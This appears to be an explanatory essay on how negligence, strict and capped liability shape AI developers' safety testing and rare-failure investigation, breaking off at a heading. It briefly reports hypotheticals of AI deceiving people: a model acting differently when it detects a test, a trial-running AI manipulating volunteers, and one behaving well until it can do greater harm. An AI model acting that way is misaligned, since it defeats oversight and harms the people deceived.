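# How Liability Rules Affect AI Safety Testing and the Investigation of Rare Failures

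## Liability rules and the two ways of looking for danger

Tort law is the part of civil law that lets injured people sue whoever caused their injury for compensation. It applies to risky activities, including AI development, even if no legislature has passed a statute about them. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), calls American regulation of AI models before their release "anemic" and expects tort law to be the main way AI is governed until that changes.

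Developers pay damages only after harm occurs, but the prospect of paying can affect how much they test beforehand, what they test for, and whether they investigate the failures they find. These effects depend in large part on the rule that decides when a developer pays. Under strict liability, the party that caused the harm pays even if it took every reasonable precaution. Under negligence, also called fault-based liability, it pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. Capped liability is either of these rules with a legal maximum on the damages.

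### What an injured person has to prove

In July 2026 Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* reported a suit by a man who alleges that bad medical advice from ChatGPT led him to put off care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. A simpler, invented version of the case is useful even without a court ruling on his claim. In this version, a man tells a chatbot that his calf is sore and he is short of breath. The chatbot replies that he has pulled a muscle and should rest. Two days later a clot reaches his lungs, and he survives with losses of $2 million.

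To win in negligence, the man must prove duty, breach, causation and damage, each as more likely than not. *Negligence Liability for AI Developers* (Choi, 2024) examines each element in turn. Duty is usually easy to prove, because modern courts recognise a general obligation not to create unreasonable risks to others. It would be harder to prove if he had suffered only financial or emotional harm. Ramakrishnan points out that a consumer defrauded by a carelessly built AI sales agent may have no negligence claim under existing doctrine.

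Breach means that the developer fell short of reasonable care, so its safety work becomes evidence, including whether it tested the chatbot on the symptoms of common emergencies and whether it read the complaints. The standard is objective. According to Choi, a developer cannot defend itself by claiming ignorance of a commonly used technique, or by pointing to industry practice if the whole industry lags, but it need not have adopted research that the field has yet to absorb. Developers already cite their safety work in their defense. When the parents of a teenager who had killed himself sued OpenAI in 2025, the company answered that GPT-4o had passed thorough testing before release, and it pointed to its published safety scorecard.

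To prove causation, the man must show that he would have gone to hospital if the chatbot had not reassured him, which is fairly simple. He must also show that the developer's *carelessness*, and not merely its chatbot, caused the injury, which is harder. If the carelessness was a missing test, he has to show that the test would have caught the problem and that the developer would then have fixed the model or held it back. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil thinks many claims will fail at this step because no one can trace the causal chain through the inside of a model, and he favours strict liability partly for that reason. Ramakrishnan replies that courts have often relaxed this burden when the carelessness was clear, most importantly in the asbestos cases. The harm must also be of a foreseeable kind, which a medical injury from medical advice surely is.

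The last requirement is damage, meaning an actual injury. If a chatbot gives the same reckless answer to someone with a pulled muscle, nobody is harmed, so there are no grounds to sue.

Under strict liability, the man does not have to prove breach. He still has to prove that the chatbot caused the clot and that the clot caused his losses, but the quality of the developer's testing no longer determines whether it owes him compensation. American courts apply this pure form of strict liability to a few abnormally dangerous activities, such as storing explosives in populated areas. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) suggests that courts could conceivably treat releasing very powerful AI as another such activity, but notes that they are reluctant to add new ones.

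A cap alters the amount and nothing else. A 2026 Florida bill on companion chatbots, for instance, proposed letting minors and their guardians sue for up to $10,000 per violation. (A firm that cannot pay the full award has a cap of its own, whatever the statute says.) With an invented cap of $500,000, the man's case comes out like this, assuming he proves everything else:

| Rule | Developer took reasonable care | Developer was careless |
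|---|---|---|
| Negligence | $0 | $2 million |
| Strict liability | $2 million | $2 million |
| Negligence with cap | $0 | $500,000 |
| Strict liability with cap | $500,000 | $500,000 |

### Product liability

The law on defective products mixes the two uncapped rules. It is only partly strict, though people often call it strict, because the victim must still prove a defect. According to Open Casebook, an online collection of law textbooks, a product that works exactly as it should can injure someone without being defective.

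Suppose one soda bottle in a hundred thousand leaves the factory with a crack. The bottle has a manufacturing defect because it departs from the intended design. The Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of American law which CALI's *Product Liability Based on Dangerous or Defective Condition* reprints, makes the seller liable for such a defect "even though all possible care was exercised". If the company instead chose glass too thin for the pressure, every bottle is weak and the defect is in the design. The Restatement then requires the victim to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the foreseeable risk. Weighing risks against the cost of alternatives is very close to what a jury does in a negligence case. California's rule stays closer to strict liability. Once the victim shows that the design was a substantial factor in the harm, the manufacturer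 must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. But the jury still weighs the gravity and likelihood of the harm against the feasibility and cost of a safer design.

The flaw behind a chatbot's bad answer is in every copy of the model, even if such answers are as rare as the cracked bottle. The man used the same model as everyone else, with the same weights (the numbers, fixed in training, that determine how it responds), and anyone who typed the same words in the same setting would have run some risk of the same reply. Claimants therefore usually plead AI misbehaviour as a design defect. Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law* describes *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, in which a mother brought a design-defect claim over her 14-year-old son's suicide and a federal court refused in May 2025 to dismiss the case. The complaint in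 *Jane Doe v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026) likewise includes strict liability claims for design defect and failure to warn, along with ordinary negligence.

The fit is imperfect. Ramakrishnan observes that training is an automated search in which developers discover a model's weights more than they design them. If the complaint is that the developer tested too little, asking a jury about "an alternative design" addresses it only indirectly. Geistfeld (2026), in *Recovering Strict Products Liability for the Age of AI*, raises a different problem. The Restatement defines a malfunction as a departure from what the maker intended. An airbag's maker intends it to open on certain physical triggers, so an airbag that does so has not malfunctioned even if the passenger is hurt. An AI developer states its safety aims as outcomes, such as "filter harmful content", so every harmful output is a malfunction,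 and the developer is strictly liable however careful it was. Geistfeld calls this a "perfection tax" on safety measures. He would ask instead whether the system performed more dangerously than properly warned consumers expect.

All this assumes that an AI model is a product, which American courts have not settled. Whittaker's *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* summarises a July 2026 statement by a group of technology barristers. According to the statement, strict product liability in England currently covers AI only inside physical goods such as robots, while the European Union's revised Product Liability Directive expressly covers software. In many courts, then, negligence is the rule that certainly applies to pure software, and even the "strict" alternative often depends on what a reasonable developer would have done.

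### Counting failures and explaining one

A reasonable developer would have looked for danger, and there are two ways to look. Aggregate testing measures how often a system fails over many trials or uses. For example, the chatbot's developer might give it ten thousand descriptions of symptoms, have doctors grade the replies, and report the share that were dangerous. Incident investigation reconstructs one failure to find its causes.

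Aggregate testing suits typical behaviour. It shows whether a new version is better than the last, and its results can be used to forecast failures. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) estimates expected failures by multiplying the number of queries by the failure rate. A one-in-a-million failure is rare in any test small enough for a person to read through, but it happens about a thousand times over a billion queries. A chatbot picks its words partly by chance, so it can pass a question once and fail it the next time. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) ran each combination of model, prompt and randomness setting 100 times. About 5.5% of responses failed even with the randomness set to zero, and testing each prompt only once or a few times understated the risk.

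A failure rate doesn't explain the failures, though, so someone has to investigate individual cases. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) describes this as working out what happened and why, including organisational as well as technical causes. After the embolism, investigators would pull the conversation log, check which version of the model was running and under what instructions, and replay the exchange with pieces removed. They might find that the chatbot dismisses breathlessness whenever the user has mentioned sport, a pattern nobody would have thought to include in a test set. In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) list what investigators need for AI agents, systems that act through software tools: activity logs, documentation of the system and access to it, and information about the tools. Developers control most of this, and Ezell and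 colleagues judge existing incident reporting insufficient for understanding agents' failures.

The investigators would still not know how often it happens, because one embolism could be a fluke, or there could be a thousand similar cases that nobody reported.

### The rule of three

How many trials would it take to rule out a rare failure by counting? Suppose the system fails with probability *p* on each trial and the trials are independent. The chance of getting through one trial cleanly is 1 − *p*, and the chance of getting through *n* of them is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than *p*, a tester needs a clean run so long that a system failing at rate *p* would produce it at most 5% of the time:

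(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *n* = ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − *p*)

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, and ln 0.05 is about −3, so *n* is about 3/*p*. Conversely, *n* trials without a failure put an upper limit of about 3/*n* on the failure rate. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended this formula to surgeons who were reporting zero complications from keyhole operations, as a reminder that complications could still occur.

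It takes 299 trials without a failure to show with 95% confidence that a system's failure rate is below one in a hundred. Showing that the rate is below one in a million takes about three million trials without a failure, or about 4.7 million if there is one failure.

Actual tests are far smaller than that. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, put typical evaluation sets at hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models can receive billions a day. A perfect score on AdvBench, a standard set of 520 harmful requests, puts an upper bound of about 0.6%, or one in 174, on the failure rate. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applied this kind of arithmetic to eight test suites and found them adequate for frequent harms but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones.

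Kaur also shows that whether a clean test is more informative than a single observed failure depends on how rare the failure is. Suppose a regulator thinks it equally likely that a system fails once in 100 uses or once in 200. By Kaur's formula, 520 clean trials cut the probability of the worse rate from 50% to about 7%. If the two possible rates are instead one in 100,000 and one in 200,000, the same clean test only cuts it to 49.9%, while one failure among the 520 trials would raise it to 67%. Almost all the information about rare failures therefore comes from the failures themselves, and a developer that wants to learn about them has to make good use of the few it observes.

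The rule of three also assumes that the trials resemble real use, and in practice this assumption is less likely to hold. Three million variations on one question are not three million independent trials. Test questions written by doctors may leave out the rambling, partly relevant details that real patients give. Kaur adds that a model may behave differently when it detects a test, in which case more trials of the same kind would not help.

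Developers can learn more from a small test by extrapolating from its results or by targeting it better. Jones and colleagues estimate how likely each query is to produce the bad behaviour, even if it has not yet done so, then use the ten highest estimates to predict the highest probability in a much larger set of queries. When they extrapolated from 900 queries to 90,000, their forecasts of misuse were within a factor of ten of the true risk 86% of the time. This method is useful, but it assumes that the test queries come from the same population as the real ones, and it depends heavily on ten data points. Kaur illustrates the benefit of targeting with an attack that succeeds against 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of safe ones. One run of it is as informative as roughly 4,400 untargeted prompts at a failure rate of one in a thousand. A developer could learn what to target from a good incident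 investigation.

This arithmetic matters in court. If the chatbot's fatal failure occurs once in a million conversations, its developer can argue that no reasonable testing programme would have found it, which would be a defence on both breach and causation. Ramakrishnan doubts that juries would accept this argument, and he found no case in which an AI developer had tried it. He would also let a victim take a case to the jury on evidence of an obvious malfunction alone, which would bring negligence somewhat closer to strict liability. Under strict liability, the argument is no defence, and the developer pays whether or not reasonable testing would have found the failure.

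## Economic models: how much safety work each rule makes worthwhile

In the simplest version of the standard economic model of accidents, which the economist Steven Shavell did much to develop, strict liability and negligence lead a developer to take the same amount of care.

The model treats safety as something a firm buys. The firm spends *x* on care. An accident that costs its victims *L* then happens with probability *p*(*x*), which falls as *x* rises. Counting everyone's losses, the expected cost is

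*x* + *p*(*x*)*L*

The best amount of care, *s*, minimizes this sum. At *s*, one more dollar of care would prevent one dollar of expected harm (−*p*′(*s*)*L* = 1).

Under strict liability the firm pays both terms, so *s* is also its cheapest choice. Under negligence, suppose courts set the standard of reasonable care at exactly *s*. A firm that spends *s* owes no damages, so its total cost is *s*. A firm that spends less pays *x* + *p*(*x*)*L*, which is at least *s* + *p*(*s*)*L* and therefore more than *s*, so the firm again spends *s*.

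Without testing, a hypothetical chatbot feature that answers health questions injures ten people a year, and each injury costs $2 million. A $3 million testing programme reduces the number injured to four, and an $8 million programme reduces it to two.

| Testing | Harm per year | Total cost, which is also the firm's cost under strict liability | Firm's cost under negligence, if the standard is the $3 million programme |
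|---|---|---|---|
| None | $20 million | $20 million | $20 million |
| $3 million | $8 million | $11 million | $3 million |
| $8 million | $4 million | $12 million | $8 million |

The $3 million programme is best for society as a whole and cheapest for the firm under both rules. (In the table, a careless firm pays for all ten injuries. In law it would owe only for the six its carelessness caused, or $12 million, which is still more than the testing costs.) The choice of rule changes only who bears the cost of the four injuries the programme doesn't prevent.

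This result holds only if the firm and the courts both know how care affects risk, the courts can see what the firm did, every victim sues, and the firm can pay them. If any of these conditions fails, the two rules can lead to different behaviour.

### How much to release, and how hard to search

A firm chooses both how much of an activity to do and how carefully to do it. Ramakrishnan illustrates this with a truck driver who takes a longer route to the grocery store because it is prettier. He drives carefully, but the extra miles put more pedestrians at risk, and few if any judges would let a jury find the detour negligent. If drivers were strictly liable, he would have to weigh his enjoyment of the prettier route against the added risk to pedestrians.

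The same reasoning applies to the chatbot feature. Suppose it earns $6 million a year before testing costs and damages. Under negligence, the firm spends $3 million on testing, makes a $3 million profit, and continues to offer the feature even though it causes $8 million of harm a year. Under strict liability, the firm would also have to pay for that harm and would lose $5 million a year, so it withdraws the feature or offers it to fewer people.

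The rules also differ in how they affect care that courts cannot see. Suppose the firm could spend another $1 million a year to have engineers read odd complaints and replay the conversations, without knowing what they were looking for, and that this would prevent one of the four remaining injuries. A strictly liable firm would gain $1 million, because it would save $2 million in damages. Under negligence, the firm would gain only if a court would otherwise blame it for not doing this work. To establish that, a victim would have to show what the engineers would have found, which usually nobody knows. The firm therefore does only the work that a court will ask about.

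This matters for the choice between aggregate testing and incident investigation. A firm can easily show a court how large its test set was and how its AI scored. It is much harder for the firm to show, or a victim to dispute, how carefully engineers examined one strange transcript. If the economic model is right, negligence therefore encourages the kinds of testing that the industry already does and documents. Strict liability encourages whatever prevents the most damages per dollar, which for rare failures will often be investigation. This is an inference from the economic model, not an observation of AI developers.

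Even strict liability would not produce the ideal amount of searching for failures. What one developer learns from a failure is useful to all of them. Weil (2024) concedes in *The limits of liability* that liability alone is a poor way to get firms to do research whose benefits they cannot keep to themselves, and he suggests prizes and public subsidies. Firms also have a reason not to search under either rule, because searching can turn up evidence that victims later use in court.

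### Failures that no known precaution would have prevented

Gabriel Weil bases his case for strict liability on these gaps. If an SUV driver hits a pedestrian, courts ask whether the driver was drunk or speeding, but not whether the trip was worth the risk or whether a lighter car would have done. In *The Case for AI Liability*, Weil (2025) expects courts to be equally narrow with AI, asking whether the developer used well-established safety practices but not whether it should have built such a system at all, given how little anyone knows about making one safe.

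In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil imagines a model capable enough to help someone shut down a major city's power grid. Its developer applies all state-of-the-art safeguards, but they are not enough. The responsible course may be to hold the model back until better safeguards exist, but a rule that requires only best practice gives the developer no reason to wait. Strict liability does, because the developer would pay however good its practices were. Weil goes further in a July 2026 manuscript that Ramakrishnan quotes, writing that "negligence doctrine has no purchase" when a failure comes from emergent behaviour that current science can neither predict nor prevent.

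Ramakrishnan thinks this is wrong about the law, because releasing a model despite a large remaining risk can itself be careless. He cites *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), in which a Pennsylvania court held that a drug company breaches its duty of care if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. In a 1951 English case about a stray cricket ball, Lord Reid said that people should not play cricket on a ground if they cannot do so without creating a substantial risk. Courts excuse the scenic drive because society accepts driving, but no such norm protects the release of a dangerous AI system. Jurors also receive a broad instruction about reasonable care that doesn't mention activity levels. Ramakrishnan adds that a developer who told jurors it had been unable to reduce the danger would risk punitive damages, which go beyond the victim's loss in order to punish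 and deter.

He is probably right that a jury could find a reckless release negligent, but that covers only releases that were unreasonable overall. Suppose a release was reasonable because its benefits were large and the developer had taken every known precaution. Under negligence, the developer then owes nothing for the rare failures that remain and gains nothing by looking for new precautions. Weil has the better argument on this narrower point. A jury would also have trouble deciding whether a release was too risky, because the answer depends on the probability of a failure too rare for any affordable test to measure. Under strict liability, the developer has to make that estimate instead, and it at least has the model and the logs.

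### Benefits the developer cannot charge for

Ramakrishnan's objection about benefits weakens Weil's case more. Strict liability makes a developer pay for all the harm it causes, but the developer does not receive all the benefits it creates.

Suppose each answer to a health question earns the developer one cent and is worth a dollar, on average, to the person who asked. One answer in ten million leads to a $2 million injury, so the expected harm is 20 cents per answer, a fifth of the benefit. A strictly liable developer would still lose an average of 19 cents per answer, and would do better to tell everyone to see a doctor. Under negligence, the developer owes nothing as long as answering was reasonable, so it profits from answering.

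Ramakrishnan gives the example of a user asking a model about safe doses of a common medicine. If the developer is liable whenever someone uses the information to harm themselves, it may make the model "clam up" far more often than is good for people. The developer might also prefer business customers to the general public, since some members of the public will have mental health problems. He thinks liability has probably driven some vaccines off the market, or reduced their production, in a similar way.

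Weil replies that if the benefits of AI outweigh the risks, developers and their customers should be willing to carry on at roughly the same pace, with customers paying higher prices. This works if the people who benefit also pay. The developer above could charge 20 cents more per answer, and most users would still find it worthwhile. It does not work for free services or for benefits to people who never use the product. For those, Weil and Shavell recommend combining strict liability with subsidies. Ramakrishnan answers that a general subsidy does not affect a developer's decision whether to answer a particular question. A developer with a $100 million grant still saves 19 cents by refusing. Only a subsidy tied to particular kinds of answer would help, and he doubts that any government could run one.

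One could restrict strict liability to abnormally dangerous capabilities, such as designing new pathogens. Ramakrishnan objects that the boundary would be hard to draw. Attacking a power grid would presumably count as abnormally dangerous, but finding flaws in software helps both attackers and defenders. As models that can find these flaws spread, releasing another one might help defenders more than attackers.

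Ramakrishnan and Weil disagree less than they seem to, however. Ramakrishnan accepts that his objection would mostly not apply to a carefully drawn strict liability rule for egregious malfunctions, such as a chatbot encouraging a user's suicide, because a malfunction that bad is strong evidence of carelessness anyway. His case for negligence is most convincing for answers that were sensible to give but turned out wrong, while Weil's case for strict liability is most convincing for rare failures that benefit nobody and that nobody yet knows how to prevent.

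### What a cap does to priorities

Suppose a developer is strictly liable for a product that fails in two ways. Small failures happen 100,000 times a year and cost $1,000 each, or $100 million in total. There is also a 1% chance each year of a disaster costing $50 billion, which is an expected cost of $500 million a year. With no cap on what the developer pays, its expected liability for the disaster is five times its liability for the small failures.

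If a legislature then caps damages at $1 billion per event, the small failures still cost the firm $100 million because each is far below the cap. The disaster now has a 1% chance of costing the firm $1 billion, which is an expected cost of $10 million. Small failures therefore cost the firm ten times as much as the disaster in expectation, although the harm to everyone else has not changed.

The cap changes which safety projects are worth paying for. Halving the number of small failures is worth $50 million a year to the firm with or without the cap. Halving the chance of the disaster is worth $250 million without the cap and $5 million with it, so a $20 million investigation that would achieve this is no longer worth funding. The small failures also show up in aggregate testing, because with 100,000 of them a year the firm can track their rate. The firm would have to infer the risk of the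 disaster from a few odd incidents, and the cap removes most of its financial reason to study them.

The firm has the least incentive to do work that would make the disaster smaller. If a faster way of shutting the system down would limit the damage to $2 billion instead of $50 billion, it would prevent an expected $480 million of harm a year. The firm would save nothing, because it would owe $1 billion in both cases.

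A cap per victim can have the same effect. If the disaster costs 100,000 people $500,000 each, a cap of $10,000 per person also reduces the firm's bill to $1 billion and does not affect the $1,000 claims.

The reversal depends on whether the victims of small failures collect their money, and few people will sue over $1,000 unless they can join a class action. If fewer than one in ten collects, the small failures cost the firm less than $10 million. Preventing the disaster then becomes the firm's priority again, although it has little financial reason to work on either problem.

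Weil opposes capping AI developers' liability. The best-known American example of a cap is the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which limits the liability of nuclear power plants. He thinks such a cap makes sense only if the main purpose of liability is to compensate victims rather than prevent catastrophes. Detailed safety regulation accompanies the nuclear cap, and he does not think anyone could yet write equivalent rules for frontier AI. The arithmetic supports his view that a cap weakens the incentive for safety work, but studies of real caps are needed to measure how strongly firms respond.

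### Firms that cannot pay

A firm that owns less than the full damages, which economists call judgment-proof, has a cap even if no statute sets one.

Ramakrishnan uses this to argue for a negligence rule. A developer worth less than $1 trillion might be able to release a model in two ways. One carries a 1% risk of $1 trillion in damage, and the other is more profitable but carries a 1% risk of $5 trillion in damage. Under strict liability, either disaster would bankrupt the developer, so it chooses the more profitable option. Under negligence, it might keep its assets if it can show that it took reasonable care, which gives it a reason to be careful.

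He also offers a more detailed example, and its numbers support a weaker conclusion than the one he draws. A developer has $5 billion in assets. A catastrophe would cost $200 billion, and its probability is 2% if the developer does nothing. Three safety regimes are on offer. Ramakrishnan gives the prices and risks but does not add up the totals, which come out as follows for a firm that cares only about expected cost:

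| Safety regime | Cost | Remaining risk | Expected harm | Expected loss of the firm's assets if it is liable | Firm's total cost if it is liable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $4 billion | $100 million | $100 million |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2 billion | $50 million | $60 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1 billion | $25 million | $75 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $200 million | $5 million | $205 million |

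The comprehensive regime would be best for society because it costs $150 million more than the advanced one and prevents a further $800 million of expected harm. Under strict liability, the firm stops at the basic regime, for a total of $60 million.

Under negligence, the firm's choice depends on the standard that courts set. If they require the advanced regime, the firm can comply for $50 million and owe no damages, or stay with the basic regime at a total cost of $60 million. It therefore complies, and the risk is half what it would be under strict liability. Ramakrishnan makes this argument, and it holds so far.

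If courts require the comprehensive regime, complying costs $200 million, while buying the basic regime and risking the firm's assets costs a total of $60 million. The firm therefore buys the basic regime, just as it would under strict liability. Ramakrishnan writes that negligence gives a "significant rational incentive" to adopt both of the better regimes, with a strength that depends on how closely the courts' idea of reasonable care matches the risk. For the comprehensive regime, that incentive can never be large enough, because the firm will not spend more than $60 million to escape liability. Yet the comprehensive regime is the correct standard in this example, the one a court would choose if it weighed costs against harms properly. To get the firm to adopt the advanced regime, the court would have to demand less than reasonable care.

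The favourable case is also fragile, because the firm saves only $10 million by complying:

- If a careless firm has less than an 80% chance of losing in court, the basic regime is cheaper again.
- Victims may fail on causation. Half of the catastrophes that occur under the basic regime would have occurred under the advanced one too, so the firm's carelessness is not *more likely than not* the cause. Courts would have to relax the burden of proof, as Ramakrishnan expects them to.
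- Under the malfunction rule that Ramakrishnan favours, he says, developers would still have a small chance of escaping liability by proving that they took care. A small chance is not enough here. A firm with the advanced regime needs to win at least 60% of the time, or the regime is not worth buying.

The size of the firm matters more than the rule. At these prices, a strictly liable firm buys the advanced regime once it has $8 billion in assets and the comprehensive one once it has $37.5 billion. Under negligence, a firm will meet an advanced standard from $4 billion and a comprehensive standard from $30 billion. Negligence therefore leads to more safety work by firms with assets between $4 billion and $8 billion, or between $30 billion and $37.5 billion, provided that courts choose the right standard for each. A company the size of Google or Microsoft is above both ranges, at least if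 all its assets can be used to pay for harm caused by its AI business. The ranges could be higher for a larger catastrophe.

These calculations leave out how companies make decisions. Under negligence, a firm's chief lawyer can tell its leaders that thorough testing might protect the company in court. The lawyer can't make that argument under strict liability, and Ramakrishnan expects decisions to pass to people who worry less about legal risk, which seems plausible. However, the example assumes that firms and courts can distinguish a 0.5% risk from a 0.1% risk for an event that has never happened, and neither could do so by testing alone.

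### Charging for near misses

Weil agrees that a firm facing certain ruin has no financial reason to care how much worse a disaster gets. He would make it pay earlier, through punitive damages in smaller cases. He imagines an AI system that runs a clinical trial and cannot find enough volunteers honestly, so it manipulates people into joining. Some of them suffer serious side effects and sue. Damages can compensate them for their injuries, but the case reveals that the system will deceive people to reach a goal, and a more capable system with that tendency could do far more harm. Weil would have the court add punitive damages for that larger risk.

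Suppose there are *N* of these warning shots for every catastrophe, and a catastrophe costs *H*. If courts add *H*/*N* to the damages in each warning-shot case, the firm pays the full expected cost of the catastrophe in instalments. This works as long as the firm can afford each instalment, so a firm that can pay at most *M* at once can cover catastrophes costing up to *N* × *M*. In Weil's example, a thousand warning shots per catastrophe would cover harms a thousand times the largest insurable loss, while ten would probably be too few to deal with the most extreme risks.

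Liability for warning shots can affect a firm's incentives as if the firm had more assets. Under strict liability, Ramakrishnan's $5 billion developer would need the incentives of a $37.5 billion firm to adopt the comprehensive regime. Eight warning shots per catastrophe would provide those incentives if each one put the firm's entire $5 billion at stake. It would take 2,000 such warning shots per catastrophe for the firm's liability to match the full harm of a $10 trillion catastrophe.

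All this assumes that safety work reduces warning shots and catastrophes in the same proportion. A developer might instead fix whatever causes the small incidents and leave the deeper fault. The assumption could also fail because, as Weil points out, an AI that better understands its situation might behave well until it had a chance to do greater harm. He accepts that his scheme fails for risks that give no warning, and says that government approval before release, as for new drugs, may then be necessary. Ramakrishnan wants regulation before release in any case.

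The proposal would also change the law by basing punitive damages on the size of the risk. Courts now reserve them for outrageous conduct, such as reckless indifference to other people's rights. To set the amount under Weil's version, a court would need someone to reconstruct the incident and work out how much worse it could have been. Incident investigation would therefore matter more than under any of the other rules, and the developer, which holds most of the evidence, would have a very large financial interest in the result.

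### Who along the supply chain should pay

In these examples, one firm does everything. In practice, one company trains a model, another may build a product on it, and a doctor or lawyer acts on its output. Each can take care, and how much care one takes affects how much is worthwhile for the others.

*Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2026) models a developer and an expert user, such as a doctor deciding whether to operate. The doctor gains from operating, but the operation injures the patient if the circumstances are wrong. The doctor can consult an AI system, which is reliable with some probability and otherwise hallucinates, giving baseless advice that is right half the time by luck. The doctor can pay to check the advice, which catches some hallucinations. The developer can pay to make the system more reliable, but the doctor cannot see whether it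 has done so. The developer and the doctor can both pay damages in full.

If the user is liable, she checks exactly when she should, because she bears the whole cost of a mistake. The developer, however, invests nothing in accuracy, since it owes no damages and cannot charge extra for an improvement that customers cannot see. If the developer is liable, it does invest, though less than would be ideal, and the user's incentives suffer. She may check too little, because someone else pays if she follows bad advice. (A user with a lot of reputation at stake may instead check too much, or avoid the AI altogether.)

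Whether user liability or developer liability is better depends on how reliable the technology already is. De Chiara and colleagues prove that user liability can be better only if it gets users to check. Above a certain level of baseline reliability, developer liability is always better. With the illustrative numbers they plot, that level is about 65%.

With those numbers, which assume a moderate harm, a liable user finds checking worthwhile until reliability reaches about 89%. If the harm is a hundred times larger, she keeps checking until reliability passes 99.9%. A system that is almost always right may therefore still need checking if its rare mistakes are harmful enough.

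The case for developer liability also depends on users being unable to see how accurate a system is. If they could, they would pay more for a better system, and user liability would lead to the best levels of both checking and investment. Credible published test results could therefore partly substitute for developer liability, at least for errors common enough to show up in tests.

De Chiara and colleagues also consider a compromise in which the user is liable unless she checked. Under this rule, users check too much, sometimes only to shift liability to the developer. Once the system is good enough that users stop checking, the developer is no longer liable and stops investing. Courts would also have to establish whether the user had checked, and sometimes what she had found.

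*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) studies an AI model provider and several competing companies that build on its model, such as travel agencies with chatbots. The provider and the companies can both reduce accidents by collecting more training data about safety. The analysis covers everyday errors that become predictably rarer with more data, and it excludes catastrophes. In the basic version, only the companies bear the cost of accidents, and the provider benefits from safety through the fees it can charge. The companies generally spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's profits, because each is competing with its rivals. The provider may spend too little, because its work helps every company but it receives only part of the gain.

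Tsoy then moves some of the existing liability from the companies to the provider, and the amount of safety work does not change. The provider raises its fees to cover its share. The companies know how much safety work the provider has done, and the two sides bargain over the fee and the companies' own safety work together, so their contract offsets any change in how the law divides liability between them. In De Chiara and colleagues' model, who pays matters a great deal because customers can't see the developer's effort and so won't pay for it.

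Tsoy's assumption is reasonable for errors that a customer can measure in a trial period. But a travel agency cannot tell whether its provider has searched for a failure that occurs once in a million conversations. Who is legally liable is therefore likely to matter most for rare failures.

In Tsoy's model, adding new liability, rather than reallocating existing liability, has two opposing effects on safety work. It encourages safety work by making accidents more expensive, but discourages it by making the business less profitable and therefore smaller. Safety spending rises if more training data would prevent most of the accidents that the new liability covers, and can fall otherwise. Weil wants developers to hold back when nobody knows how to prevent a failure, so a smaller business is partly what he intends. But a developer facing liability for such failures may also spend less on the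 ones it could have fixed.

A rule that applies to only one party can have side effects too. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) studies minimum safety standards instead of liability. Suppose a regulator sets a weak minimum for the companies that adapt a model and none for its original developer. The developer can then cut its safety work, knowing that the companies will have to make up the difference, and the final product can be less safe than with no rule. Well-chosen standards for both parties avoid this and can leave both better off. Tsoy, who models costs and competition differently, does not find the backfiring effect, so it may not be general. Still, if courts held only the companies that deploy AI to a standard of reasonable care, that standard would work much like a regulatory minimum, and the original developer could be tempted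 to cut its safety work for the same reason.

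## Economic and legal theory: when liability makes firms prefer not to know

In most of the examples so far, victims could prove their case whatever the developer did. In practice they often can't, because the best evidence is in the developer's files. Testing a model or investigating an incident adds to those files, which victims may obtain through discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant documents.

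Suppose an engineer investigates the chatbot that mistook a blood clot for a pulled muscle, and reports that it dismisses breathlessness whenever the user has mentioned sport. The report helps the injured man prove causation, and it helps anyone else who received the same advice, including people who never suspected the chatbot. If the developer leaves the flaw in place, the report shows that the developer knew about it, and a jury may add punitive damages. Ramakrishnan notes that a company can cite its investigations as proof of reasonable care, but the victims' lawyers can attack the same documents.

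### The price of finding out

Suppose a product has a 10% chance of having a hazard, which will do $100 million of harm if nobody fixes it. A $1 million test would reveal the hazard, and a fix would cost $30 million. The firm is strictly liable.

Testing costs the firm $4 million on average, which is $1 million for the test plus a 10% chance of paying for the fix. Not testing leads to $10 million of expected harm, but the firm pays only if victims can prove their case without its records. If *q* is the chance that they can, not testing costs the firm $10 million × *q* on average. When *q* is below 40%, this is less than $4 million, so the firm doesn't test. Society then bears $10 million of expected harm that it could have avoided for $4 million.

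If the firm tested and found the hazard, it would fix it, because its test records would make the victims' case much easier to prove. If those records raised the chance of proof to 80%, leaving the hazard alone would cost the firm an expected $80 million, plus any punitive damages, while the fix would cost only $30 million. If nobody tests, the chance of proof stays at *q* = 20%, and a real hazard costs the firm an expected $20 million, which is less than the fix.

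In this example, the records don't affect the decision to test. A firm that could keep its results secret forever would have the same 40% threshold. At *q* = 20%, it would find the hazard and leave it unfixed, so the $1 million test would save it nothing. At 35%, it would fix the hazard, but the average saving of $500,000 would not cover the cost of the test.

Records matter more once people have been hurt, which has usually happened by the time anyone investigates an incident. Suppose the hazard, if real, has already caused $20 million of the $100 million of harm, and the people injured don't know what caused it. An investigation that confirms the hazard now costs the firm $30 million for the fix plus, with an 80% chance of proof, an average of $16 million in damages. The average cost of investigating rises to $5.6 million and the threshold to 56%. A firm therefore has more reason to avoid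 investigating an incident than to avoid an equally revealing test before release.

### When courts excuse ignorance

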